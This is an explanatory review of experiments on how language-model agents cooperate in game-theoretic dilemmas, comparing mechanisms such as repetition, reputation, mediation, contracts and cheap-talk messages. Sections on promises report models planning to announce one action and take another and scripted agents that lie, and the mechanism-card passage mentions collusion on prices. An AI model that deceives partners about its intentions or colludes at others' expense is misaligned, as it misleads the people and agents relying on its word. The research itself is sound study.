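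Tewolde and colleagues tried all three values of δ and varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from two to four. Reputation worked better at lower values of δ, the opposite of what the incentives imply. It also worked better with shorter histories, perhaps because models handle long ones poorly.

The way the experiment scores a game may explain part of the reversal. Instead of ending games at random, the researchers ran each one for 15 rounds and weighted each round by the chance that a randomly ended game would reach it. The first round therefore counts for about 30% of the score when δ is 0.7, but only 13% when δ is 0.9. Under reputation, models cooperated more with partners who had no record than with partners who had just cooperated, so cooperation may well have been higher in the first round than in later ones. Suppose models cooperate 80% of the time in the first round and 40%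 afterwards, whatever δ is. The weighted rate would still fall from 52% at 0.7 to 45% at 0.9. Comparing the unweighted rates round by round would show whether any reversal remains.

When the same partners met repeatedly, the results barely changed with either parameter. The average payoff was 1.77 points a round at the main setting and 1.86 when δ fell to 0.7; full cooperation would have earned 2. Cooperation can be an equilibrium at every δ tested, because all the values are well above 0.5, below which the formula turns negative. The results therefore don't show that the models ignored the future. A test at a δ of 0.3 would be more informative, because steady cooperation is no longer an equilibrium there. Models that still cooperated would be following a habit of repeated play rather than the incentive.

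The incentives change more sharply in Affonso's ten-round games, since nobody can punish a defection in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through round nine, then dropped to 0.0% in the last, although the rules and payoffs had not changed. A rule that relies on future punishment would restrain Gemini 3 Pro only while more rounds remain. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten, so something other than the threat of punishment keeps it cooperating.

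### Why Claude defects in one study and cooperates in another

Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated far more in Affonso's games than in the one-round games of Tewolde and colleagues, so a difference in model version cannot fully explain the gap. The payoffs do not seem to explain it well either. In both prisoner's dilemmas, a player gains as many points by defecting against a cooperator as each player gains when both switch from defection to cooperation (1 point in one study and 2 in the other).

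The number of rounds probably accounts for much of the gap. When Tewolde and colleagues let players meet repeatedly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 1.81 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, up from 1.28 in the one-round version. An average that close to 2 requires a great deal of mutual cooperation. The model, the payoffs and the instruction to maximize its own points were the same in both versions, so the instruction alone does not make Claude defect.

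Repetition does not explain why Claude cooperates in a round it knows is the last. The instructions may matter, since the sample prompt Affonso shows does not include an instruction to maximize points, and a model without that goal may reasonably care about fairness. The opponents may matter too. Affonso's included scripts such as tit-for-tat, which reward cooperation, while Tewolde and colleagues paired Claude only with language models.

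Another two-by-two design could separate these causes. It would vary the number of rounds (one or ten) and whether the model is told to maximize points, while keeping the opponents and payoffs the same. If Claude cooperated in round ten without the instruction but not with it, the missing goal would be the likely reason for the cooperation.

### What reasoning traces can establish

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, can reveal a misunderstanding that isn't apparent from the choice alone. The traces showed that models read the first similarity prompt in incompatible ways and invented payoffs when the prompt gave only rankings. Traces can also show whether a model has noticed a fine or calculated an expected payoff correctly.

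A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of why it chose as it did. At 50% similarity, Kimi K2.6 twice calculated that cooperating and defecting had equal expected value. It cooperated with certainty in one answer because that made mutual cooperation possible, and defected in the other because defecting was safer. The calculation was the same both times, so it cannot account for the difference. Gemini 3 Flash also defected in one-round games with its reasoning switched off, so it did not need to write out an argument to reach that choice.

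Counting motives across many traces does not solve this, because the counts show which arguments the models produced but not which ones determined their choices. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, a second language model checked each trace for 17 kinds of justification and found self-interest in all scenarios and for all models, but hardly any concern for the players' combined welfare. But the prompts had told the models to maximize their own points, so the traces may partly repeat the instruction. The arguments based on similarity are more informative because they became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of traces.

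Affonso found references to fairness and mutual benefit in Claude's traces even in the last round, and suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake. But he concedes that these models may simply not be inclined to reason backward from the end of the game. Explaining in the prompt that the opponent is a script and that nobody receives its points could help decide between the two. If Claude cooperates out of fairness, it should then have less reason to cooperate in round ten. If it is failing to think about the end, its behavior should stay much the same.

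## Four cooperation mechanisms compared on the same models

A designer choosing between rules needs to see all of them tried on the same agents in the same games. Tewolde and colleagues ran what they believe is the first such comparison of cooperation mechanisms. A cooperation mechanism is an institution added to a game so that self-interested players can reach an outcome better for all of them. They compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts with a control condition that had no added mechanism.

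### Models, games and rules

The experiments used five models in six configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both set to reason briefly; Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning; GPT-4o; and Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba. Every model was instructed to maximize its own total points.

Two of the four dilemmas are the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game from the first section. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that many points. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both charge 5, either could earn 6 instead of 5 by charging 4. If both charge 4, either could earn 5 instead of 4 by charging 3, and the same reasoning continues until both charge 2.

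In the trust game, an investor who has already given a partner 1 point decides whether to hand over another 4. The partner's business quadruples whatever it receives. Without seeing the investor's decision, the partner decides whether to share the proceeds equally. If the investor hands over the 4 points and the partner shares, each ends up with 10. If the partner keeps everything instead, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. The partner always earns more by keeping everything, so a self-interested investor holds back, and each player ends up with 4.

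The prompts for the four mechanisms add a description of the new rule to the game:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players change partners every round. In one version they see their new partner's recent rounds. In a second version they also see the recent rounds of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.
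- Under mediation, players may let a mediator choose their action, and its published plan depends on how many of them do so.
- Under contracts, players can agree to pay each other depending on what they do.

The mechanisms all let players act as they would in the original game, and none adds points from outside. Tewolde and colleagues left out non-binding messages because defecting remains the dominant action whatever players say.

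The six configurations played every possible match-up three times, except under reputation, where partners had to vary. This produced 8,586 decisions per configuration and more than 50,000 in total. Payoffs were rescaled so that the games could be combined, with 0 as what players earn if everyone defects and 1 as what they earn if everyone cooperates. Three repeats are too few to judge a single match-up, so the evidence comes from averages across match-ups.

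### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in theory. If a game has an equilibrium and some other outcome that every player strictly prefers, each mechanism lets players get the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points after somebody has defected. This excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out.

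The theorem does not rule out universal defection, which remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. A player who expects everyone else to defect and to reject any contract has nothing to gain by behaving differently.

The theorem also assumes that players see more of the history than the models did. For mechanisms that show only recent rounds, or a reputation mechanism that shows only the partner's own record, the paper proves a weaker result, in which the threats need not be credible. The guarantees for mediation and contracts are therefore somewhat stronger than those for repetition and reputation as tested.

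### When repetition makes cooperation pay

The proof for repetition uses the first section's strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and then always defecting, which game theorists call grim trigger. That section calculated totals for the prisoner's dilemma with an 80% chance of another round. For any chance δ, steady cooperation earns 2 / (1 − δ) and defecting now earns 3 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. The comparison is the same in every later round because the expected future is always the same. The threat is also credible, since a player whose partner defects forever can only lose by cooperating.

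In other games, if a player gains g once by defecting and then loses L in each later round, grim trigger works when δ is at least g / (g + L). In the public goods game, both g and L are half a point, so the threshold is again 1/2. In the traveler's dilemma, a player who undercuts gains 1 point and then loses 3 points a round, so the threshold is 1/4. The partner in the trust game gains 10 and then loses 6 a round, so the threshold is 0.625. The 80% chance in the experiment exceeds all of these thresholds.

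### The ranking

The means in the last column are the main result. The other columns show the published average payoffs for each game, converted to the same scale.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
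| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Repetition, mediation and contracts beat both versions of reputation in every game. In the traveler's dilemma, reputation did no better than no mechanism.

The order of the top three mechanisms is less certain. Contracts lead mediation by 0.40 in the public goods game but by no more than about 0.04 elsewhere, and in the trust game they score below both mediation and repetition. With the other history lengths and values of δ from the previous section, repetition matched contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, scoring between 0.84 and 0.86.

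Repetition did not score higher where the incentive to cooperate was stronger, either. It did best in the trust game, where the threshold for δ is highest, and poorly in the traveler's dilemma, where the threshold is lowest. The models had enough reason to cooperate in both games, so something other than the size of the punishment must explain the difference.

The ranking nearly reverses in the stag hunt, which the study includes as a check but leaves out of its averages. Joint stag hunting was worth 5 points, and players averaged 3.67 without a mechanism. The two versions of reputation raised this to 4.96 and 4.89, while contracts raised it to 4.33, the lowest of any mechanism. A stag hunter needs confidence in its partner, which a record of past hunts can provide.

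The similarity scores discussed in the previous section offer a further mechanism. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* computed scores from how often two models gave the same answers on a test, then had the models play the prisoner's dilemma knowing their score. With tests of moral reasoning or personality, the models recovered about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. With a very hard academic exam, on which the models often disagreed, they defected almost every time. The paper ranks similarity second, just above mediation, but it compares similarity's result in the prisoner's dilemma alone with mediation's average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mediation reached 83% and repetition 77%, so similarity would rank below both. Even this comparison is rough, because the similarity experiment used different models.

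### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the players still have to find it. How much they need to assume about each other depends on the mechanism. A well-designed contract can make cooperating the dominant action once everyone has signed, as the fine in the second section did. A repeated game gives a player a reason to cooperate only if the player expects its partner to cooperate and to punish defection. If the partner always defects, defecting is the best response no matter how likely another round is. Under reputation, players need to expect the same of a series of strangers.

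In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde offers a different explanation, which he calls strategic legibility: how easily an agent can understand what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. A contract states the new payments, and mediation reduces the final choice to whether to delegate. But reputation requires an agent to interpret a history, work out what it predicts and decide how to respond.

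Some of the results fit this conjecture. Showing the extended record lowered the score in all four games, although it gave players more relevant information. Under reputation, 58% of the reasoning traces mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) adds support by showing that, in games where players lacked some information, the models often held useful information about the game internally but struggled to keep it stable and act on it. They also gave more weight to the beginning and end of an interaction than to its middle, but this uneven weighting can explain little here because the prompts showed only three rounds of history.

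Other results fit it less well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extended record did slightly better than the simple one in two of the five parameter settings. The uncertainty in the traces fits the first explanation just as well, because players under reputation have more to guess about their partners. GPT-4o also randomized under mediation despite having found the dominant action, and misreading the rule cannot explain it there. Contracts failed to solve the stag hunt for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which led Tewolde and colleagues to suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the view that contracts succeed because they are easy to read.

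If reputation fails because its histories are hard to read, it should work better as later models get better at reading them. Better reading may not help much if the cause is instead that players cannot tell what strangers will do.

An experiment could separate the explanations by changing how a rule is presented while keeping its incentives the same. Researchers could replace the partner's history with a single line stating how often it cooperated, or place a contract's payments within several pages of terms. If legibility matters, cooperation should rise with the one-line summary and fall with the longer contract. The summary should avoid phrases such as "in good standing", because they would also suggest a norm.

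The opposite test keeps the history but removes uncertainty about partners by telling the model that all its future partners are scripts that defect against anyone whose record shows a recent defection. A large rise in cooperation would suggest that this uncertainty was the main obstacle. Researchers could also ask a model, before it acts, how many points each action would earn and what it expects its partner to do. If it answers correctly and still makes the worse choice, the rule was legible enough.

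### What the comparison leaves open

Tewolde stresses that the ranking applies only to the particular implementations tested, one or two for each family of mechanisms. A major difference between the mechanisms is that contracts and mediators were chosen by a vote, while repetition and reputation had no such stage. Each player drafted a proposal, all players voted for the proposals they approved of, and the software picked one of those with the most votes. A contract then took effect only if everyone signed it.

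Voting and signing may themselves have raised cooperation, separately from any effect of the payments or the mediator's plan. A player who learns that everyone has signed a contract rewarding cooperation has good reason to expect the others to cooperate. Players under the reputation mechanism never had a chance to agree on what counts as a bad record. Voting may also have done harm, because a badly drafted proposal could win.

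Two more conditions would show how much the voting procedure matters. In one, the researchers would give players a sound contract without a vote. In the other, players using the reputation mechanism would first vote on a norm for judging each other. The first is also closer to a real marketplace, where the operator would probably write the standard terms.

The games are also simplified. The software collected every payment, the mediator followed its published plan, and nobody could falsify a record or return under a new name. The ranking doesn't measure what each mechanism would cost to run or how often it would break down. Repetition needs no enforcement of payments and no trusted third party, an advantage that its score doesn't reflect.

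The means also depend on the mix of models, since they give GPT-4o the same weight as GPT-5.2. In a simulated population where higher-scoring models displaced lower-scoring ones, repetition, mediation and contracts all ended above 0.99. The gaps between these three may therefore come largely from the weaker models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that newer models still defect in the plain prisoner's dilemma, but did not retest the four mechanisms on them.

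### Mechanism cards

Designers control different things in different marketplaces, so there may be no single best mechanism. Tewolde proposes publishing a "mechanism card" for each one, modeled on the cards in which AI companies describe a model's purpose, evaluation and limits. It would list the infrastructure the mechanism needs, its formal model and guarantees, the implementation tested, its measured performance and any safety failures. The failures matter because agents can cooperate at other people's expense, for example by colluding on prices.

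A card for repetition might contain the following entries, based on the experiments described so far.

| Field | Entry for repetition |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Agents can recognize each other, see past actions and expect to meet again |
| Guarantee | Cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.25 to 0.625, depending on the dilemma; universal defection is also an equilibrium |
| Implementation | 80% chance of another round, with the last three rounds shown |
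| Performance | Mean of 0.587, from 0.33 in the public goods game to 0.89 in the trust game |
| Known failure | In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round |

The card would also need to list the models tested and the date of the tests. A designer could then see whether anyone had tried the mechanism on agents like those now entering the market.

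## Communication protocols and non-binding promises

Tewolde and colleagues left non-binding messages out of their comparison because talk cannot make cooperation worthwhile in a one-round social dilemma. That reason does not apply to the stag hunt, where each player already wants to cooperate if the others will. Game theorists call messages that are free to send and bind nobody cheap talk. A communication protocol sets who may send such messages, when, and who receives them. It is one of the easiest institutions for a marketplace to add, since nobody has to collect a fine or hold a deposit.

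### What a message can change

Suppose a player in the two-player stag hunt from the first section thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability q. Hunting stag earns 4 points if the partner also hunts stag and nothing otherwise, which averages 4q. Hunting hare earns 3 points if the partner hunts stag and 2 otherwise, which averages 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. Stag is therefore the better choice when q exceeds 2/3.

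A player who starts with q at 50% should therefore hunt hare. If the partner announces "stag" and the announcement raises q to 90%, stag earns 3.6 points and hare 2.9, so stag becomes the best response even though the payoffs haven't changed. A partner who expects to be believed also has a reason to keep its word, because it gets 4 points for hunting stag and only 3 for hunting hare.

A player still has reason to doubt a partner who announces "stag". A partner who plans to hunt hare earns 3 points if the other player hunts stag and 2 if not, so it would also announce "stag". A suspicious player therefore learns nothing from the announcement, since partners would make it whether they planned to hunt stag or hare.

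In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate does not help, even if the other player trusts it completely, because defecting earns that player one point more than cooperating whether or not the sender keeps the promise. Every sender would make the promise, because a sender gains 2 points when the other player cooperates, whatever the sender does.

Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that costless messages can carry information, and Farrell showed in 1987 that they can help players settle on one of several equilibria, as *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) recounts. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) adds the condition that the players' interests must be sufficiently aligned. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium too, in which everyone ignores the messages. In theory, then, talk can work in a stag hunt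 but isn't guaranteed to. It can also help in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is one of several equilibria. Enforceable promises are a different institution from talk.

### One word before the hunt

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tests a four-player stag hunt that is unusually favorable to communication. If all four players hunt stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise, stag hunters get nothing. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, and so gains nothing by luring them into hunting stag. Hunting stag has the higher expected score if the chance that all three other players will do so is above 30%. If they decide independently and are equally likely to hunt stag, each must do so with a probability above about 67%.

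Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 played games of three rounds each. In one condition, every model broadcast a single word of its choice before the four acted. No model in the mixed groups hunted stag without these messages, while the paper originally reported a cooperation rate of 48.3% with them. The word "stag" appeared in over 70% of the cooperative messages.

El Mir and colleagues, who share an author with that paper, cite 96.7% for the same result, a figure from a revised version of the paper. The abstract that Madmoun and Lahlou published in conference proceedings in 2026 still gives 48.3%. Both figures describe the groups of four different models.

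The higher figure is almost certainly correct. The original version also covers groups made up of two pairs from the same model families. It reports that, with messages, these groups cooperated 50.0% of the time and every player earned exactly 30 points. Players can all earn 30 points in three rounds only if everyone hunts stag every time, which is a cooperation rate of 100%. The original rates therefore appear to be half the true ones, perhaps because the count treated each message as an uncooperative decision. With the correction, messages raised cooperation in the same-family groups from 52.2% to 100%, whereas the original rates implied that messages had little effect.

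GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, likewise went from no cooperation to perfect coordination when they could communicate. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* reports an effect in the same direction for people. Since communication helped such different players, in a game where messages can matter in theory, there is good reason to expect it to help later models too.

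The size of the effect is less certain because the message stage gave each model both a communication channel and an instruction to send a word that would help it coordinate with the others. A useful control would give models the same instruction but deliver none of their words.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a game that tempts players to free-ride. Four players each received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and could put them into a pot, which grew by 60% before all four shared it equally. Each contributed token therefore returned 0.4 tokens to its giver. Players could then pay 1 token to make another player lose 3. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. If nobody had contributed or punished, each player would have finished with 200. Contributions of 71% are worth about 285 tokens per player before punishment, so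 punishment must have destroyed more than half of that.

When the pot was quadrupled instead, contributions with messages reached 100%. At that multiplier, a contributed token returns a whole token to its giver, so players gain nothing by keeping it. The average payoff rose only from 457.9 to 480.0, although full contribution over ten rounds yields 800 before punishment. A designer who looked only at contributions would have approved the message channel in both cases.

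### The partner's words or any words

A message may change behavior because of what it says or because it adds text to the prompt. Lorè and colleagues tried to separate these two effects using four small open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2). Pairs of copies played ten rounds, with or without exchanging one sentence before each round. The rate at which models changed their action from one round to the next fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them.

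Much of the switching was not strategic. Without messages, Qwen changed its action after every round in 91.5% of its records. It did so even in Harmony, where cooperating always earns more than defecting.

Messages also made the cooperative action more common, by 18 to 23 percentage points in each of four games, including Harmony, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. If incentives drove the change, the gains should vary more between games, since a player in Harmony needs no reassurance. Their similarity suggests that the messages mainly interrupted a habit of alternating. The test isn't decisive, because repetition gives messages some strategic use in the prisoner's dilemma too.

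The researchers then replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. The table shows the effects in percentage points, and a positive number means the model was less likely to switch than with no message.

| Latest message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, presented as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

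Qwen's behavior depended on both the content of the message and its apparent sender. Falcon became steadier by about the same amount whether it was given its partner's message or irrelevant text. The latest message had almost no effect on Granite, although messages over a whole game cut its switching by 73.5 points. Granite's steadiness probably came from earlier messages or from having written its own.

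A channel's benefit could thus be entirely a placebo effect in one model and partly genuine in another. Larger models may not alternate in the first place, and messages would then have no such habit to interrupt.

### Agents that announce stag and hunt hare

El Mir and colleagues returned to the four-player hunt and replaced one of the models with a script that always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare. They call such an agent Byzantine, after a classic computer science problem in which generals must agree on a plan although some are traitors. The stag hunt cannot succeed with one such script in the group, so anyone who notices does best to hunt hare.

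The other players chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second, and still 38% in the fifth and last, although the prompt listed every earlier message and action. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, which usually switched permanently to hare after the first betrayal, earned 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama, which usually did not, earned 0.45. After four failed hunts, Qwen reasoned in one trace that the repeated friendly words might show growing trust.

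This persistence depends on the model and, for some models, also on group size. GPT-4o switched permanently in all 27 trials in groups of four, but in fewer than half of its trials in groups of five and six.

The script gained nothing by lying, since it would have earned the same 3 points if it had announced "hare". A second version of the script, which hunted hare only half the time, earned 2.64 points a round. That was more than the 2.37 earned by the players it deceived, but less than the 3 it could have guaranteed itself by always hunting hare. The experiment therefore tests what a broken or malicious agent can do. It provides little evidence about self-interested liars, who do have something to gain in the two-player version of the hunt.

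### Who hears whom

The same study varied who could hear whom. Under broadcast, everyone heard everyone. In a ring, each player heard its two neighbors. In a star, the center player heard all the others, who heard only the center. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four players hunted stag.

| | Broadcast | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt describes who can hear whom | 70% | 5% | 0% |
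| Prompt does not mention it | 100% | 100% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapsed because agents reasoned about hidden messages, not because they lacked the information. But the two prompts differed in other ways. The one that described the network also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other omitted the number of players and the past actions of players outside the agent's view. The broadcast column shows that such differences matter, because group cooperation there was 30 points lower under the prompt that described the network, even though no messages were hidden.

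A collapse was not inevitable under these incentives either. To make hunting stag worthwhile, an agent in the ring that trusts its two neighbors needs only a 30% chance that the unseen player will also hunt stag. An outer agent in the star that trusts the center needs a chance of about 55% for each of the two players it cannot hear. Everyone hunting hare is still an equilibrium, so pessimism can sustain itself, but the pessimism seems to have come from the wording of the prompt.

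These results are therefore mostly evidence about how particular models interpret a prompt. They do not justify keeping agents ignorant of the network, since a more capable agent may work out that it is missing messages or open its own channel. Letting every agent hear all the others is the safer choice in a stag hunt because it removes a reason for doubt, regardless of how the prompt is worded.

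### Promises that are worth breaking

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models acted differently from the public announcements assigned to them in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers told each model what it and the others had supposedly announced, then asked for its real action in one of six one-round games.

The experiments covered every possible combination of announcements, including many that nobody should keep. For example, if five agents all announce that they will visit a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half of them go, an agent that stays at home breaks its word but saves itself 5 points and harms nobody. Models broke their word in 72.9% of the cases where they could gain without hurting the group, but in only 38.4% of the cases where their gain would hurt it. Designers should worry mainly about the second kind of case.

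Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations that models gave for 20,428 broken announcements. Most explanations showed little sign that the model recognized it was breaking a promise. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have recognized this without mentioning it.

A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let models make their own promises. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose its action after seeing all the announcements. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

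One of the games, the diner's dilemma, is a five-player prisoner's dilemma in which the diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 points and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner nets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But switching to the expensive dish adds 5 points of enjoyment and only 1.2 points to a diner's share of the bill, so each diner does better by ordering it, whatever the others order.

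GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in this game. In the weakest-link game, where the group's reward depends on the lowest effort by any player and players want to match each other, it broke only 15.3%, and Claude broke none. The theory of cheap talk predicts this difference, which is the best evidence in these studies that incentives affect whether models do what they announce.

However, the break rate is not enough to tell who loses. Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma by promising to order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. Groups of five Llamas earned almost the full 3 points each, while GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.

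Most of the deviations from announced actions were planned. In the conditions with the most deviations, over 90% followed a private plan that named one action to announce and another to take. The prompts may have encouraged this. They included separate questions about what the model would do and what it would say, and before the final choice they repeated the plan and the fact that the choice was private.

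### Speaking at once or in turn

Agents in *When Agents Lie* made their announcements one after another, while those in the stag hunt studies made them simultaneously. None of these experiments compares the two protocols in the same game. Moving one Llama agent from first speaker to last among four GPT-5.2 agents lowered its payoff in the diner's dilemma from 0.82 to 0.23 points, but all the agents still spoke in turn and saw every announcement before acting, so this result doesn't show how simultaneous announcements would change payoffs.

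When agents need to do different things, their incentives give a reason to have them speak in turn. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player must take a loss or everyone takes a larger one. If five players announce their choices at the same time, all of them might volunteer or none might, but if they speak in turn, the last can see whether anyone has volunteered yet. In a stag hunt, a later speaker can repeat the first speaker's word. Whether models would use the speaking order this way is still an open question.

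### What an announcement means

In the diner's dilemma, a Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute such gaps to how the models interpreted announcements. Llama behaved as if they were binding, while the other two models treated them as non-binding.

The payoffs allow a check on this. If the other four always order expensive, Llama gets 2 points for ordering expensive and loses 1.8 for ordering cheap, so its average of 0.02 means it ordered cheap in about half the rounds. Among other Llamas, it ordered cheap nearly every time, although the others had announced "expensive". An agent that matched its order to the announcements would not have done that, so Llama may simply be inclined to order cheap. Running the same mixed groups without announcements would settle the matter, because if Llama lost as much,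 a misunderstanding could not be the cause.

A protocol can give each message type a fixed meaning, for instance by defining "intention" as a plan that the sender may change without penalty. Shi and colleagues suggest testing such explicit instructions. In the diner's dilemma, a definition could at most protect an agent that misreads announcements, because each agent would still gain by ordering the expensive meal.

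A menu of standard messages should help more in a stag hunt, where agents want others to understand them. In one of El Mir and colleagues' trials, all the players announced "stag", but with different capitalization. GPT-4o took this as a possible sign of uncertainty and hunted hare. A menu of two standard messages would have removed that doubt. This argument depends on how current models read language, and a later model may not need a menu.

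### Keeping a record

After each round in *When Agents Lie*, the agents saw every announcement next to the action that followed it. They rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and the ratings went into the next round's prompt. In groups that mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude, both models began the diner's dilemma by announcing "cheap" and ordering the expensive meal about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced "expensive". Trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but the payoff stayed at 2 points.

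One would expect this from the incentives. Once the others can see that an agent lies, its false promises stop influencing them, but ordering the expensive option still earns more. In the volunteer's dilemma, with the same kind of record visible, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and between 33% and 38% by the fifth.

These experiments include no comparison group without a record, so they cannot show how much of the increase in honesty came from the record. The diner's dilemma does show that agents can become accurate about their intentions without becoming more cooperative. A record can change what they order only if breaking an announcement carries a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of later business.

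## Contracts and other commitment devices

A promise stops being cheap talk once breaking it carries a penalty. A commitment device is anything that makes a promise about future action enforceable or verifiable. The two main kinds that researchers have given language models are contracts, which transfer points between players depending on their actions, and programs, which players publish before the game and which then act for them.

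### How a payment changes the dilemma

Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a player who defects alone pays t points to the one who cooperated. Against a cooperator, a player now earns 2 points by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. Against a defector, it earns t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If t exceeds 1, cooperating is better in both cases, so it is the dominant action. The table shows the outcomes for t = 2, with the row player's points first.

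| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Player defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so players no longer have to trust each other. Neither player gives up any points when both cooperate.

Both players have to agree to the contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite the economists Jackson and Wilkie, who showed in 2005 that players do not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if each can only promise payments unilaterally.

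### From proposal to payment

A contract among agents can fail at any of its five steps: somebody proposes terms, the group selects one proposal, the players accept or reject it, they act, and an enforcer collects the payments.

*Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, fixed the form of the contract and let GPT-4 agents choose only the size of the payment. Contracts tripled the average reward in a prisoner's dilemma and raised the total by 40% in a public goods game. In Harvest, where apples grow back faster near other apples, agents could agree to charge anyone who picked an apple in a sparse area. Total reward rose by a third across five runs, and the apples lasted an average of 18 rounds instead of 13. But the agents did worse when they could also choose whom to contract with and for how long. Agents also sometimes rejected contracts. In one public goods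 run, an agent did so and kept its money, and others copied it until the group gave up on contracts.

The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested drafted the payments themselves. Each proposal assigned a payment to every action, such as +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, and the other players supplied or received the points. Incentives depend on the margin, which is the payment for the cooperative action minus the payment for the selfish one. The table lists the margins that the payoffs require alongside the quality of the proposals. An action is dominant here if it is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better.

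| Game | Margin that makes cooperation an equilibrium | Margin that makes it dominant | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | At least 0.5 | More than 0.5 | 94% made cooperation dominant |
| Prisoner's dilemma | At least 1 | More than 1 | 81% made cooperation dominant |
| Traveler's dilemma | At least 1 over a price of 4 | 2 or 3, depending on the price | Claude's usually achieved only an equilibrium |
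| Trust game | At least 10 | At least 10 | 83% of Claude's achieved either, and 50% to 67% of other models' |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-30B's proposals tended to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium without making cooperation dominant. Defecting gains exactly 1 point whatever the other player does, so a contract has this effect only if it offsets exactly that 1 point, which leaves every player indifferent between cooperating and defecting. One more point would have made cooperation dominant. In the trust game, the partner gains 10 points by keeping everything, so a penalty that is more than enough in the prisoner's dilemma can be far too small.

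Bad drafts did limited damage because one sound proposal was often enough. In most games, though not the trust game, at least one contract won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. All the players then signed the winning contract at even higher rates.

A signed contract can still divide the gains badly. Groups in the public goods game averaged 1.44 points per player out of a possible 1.5, but Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 and Claude only 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Claude's figure has an error margin of 0.62, so a few games with very large payments may explain much of the gap. A cap on payments would limit such losses.

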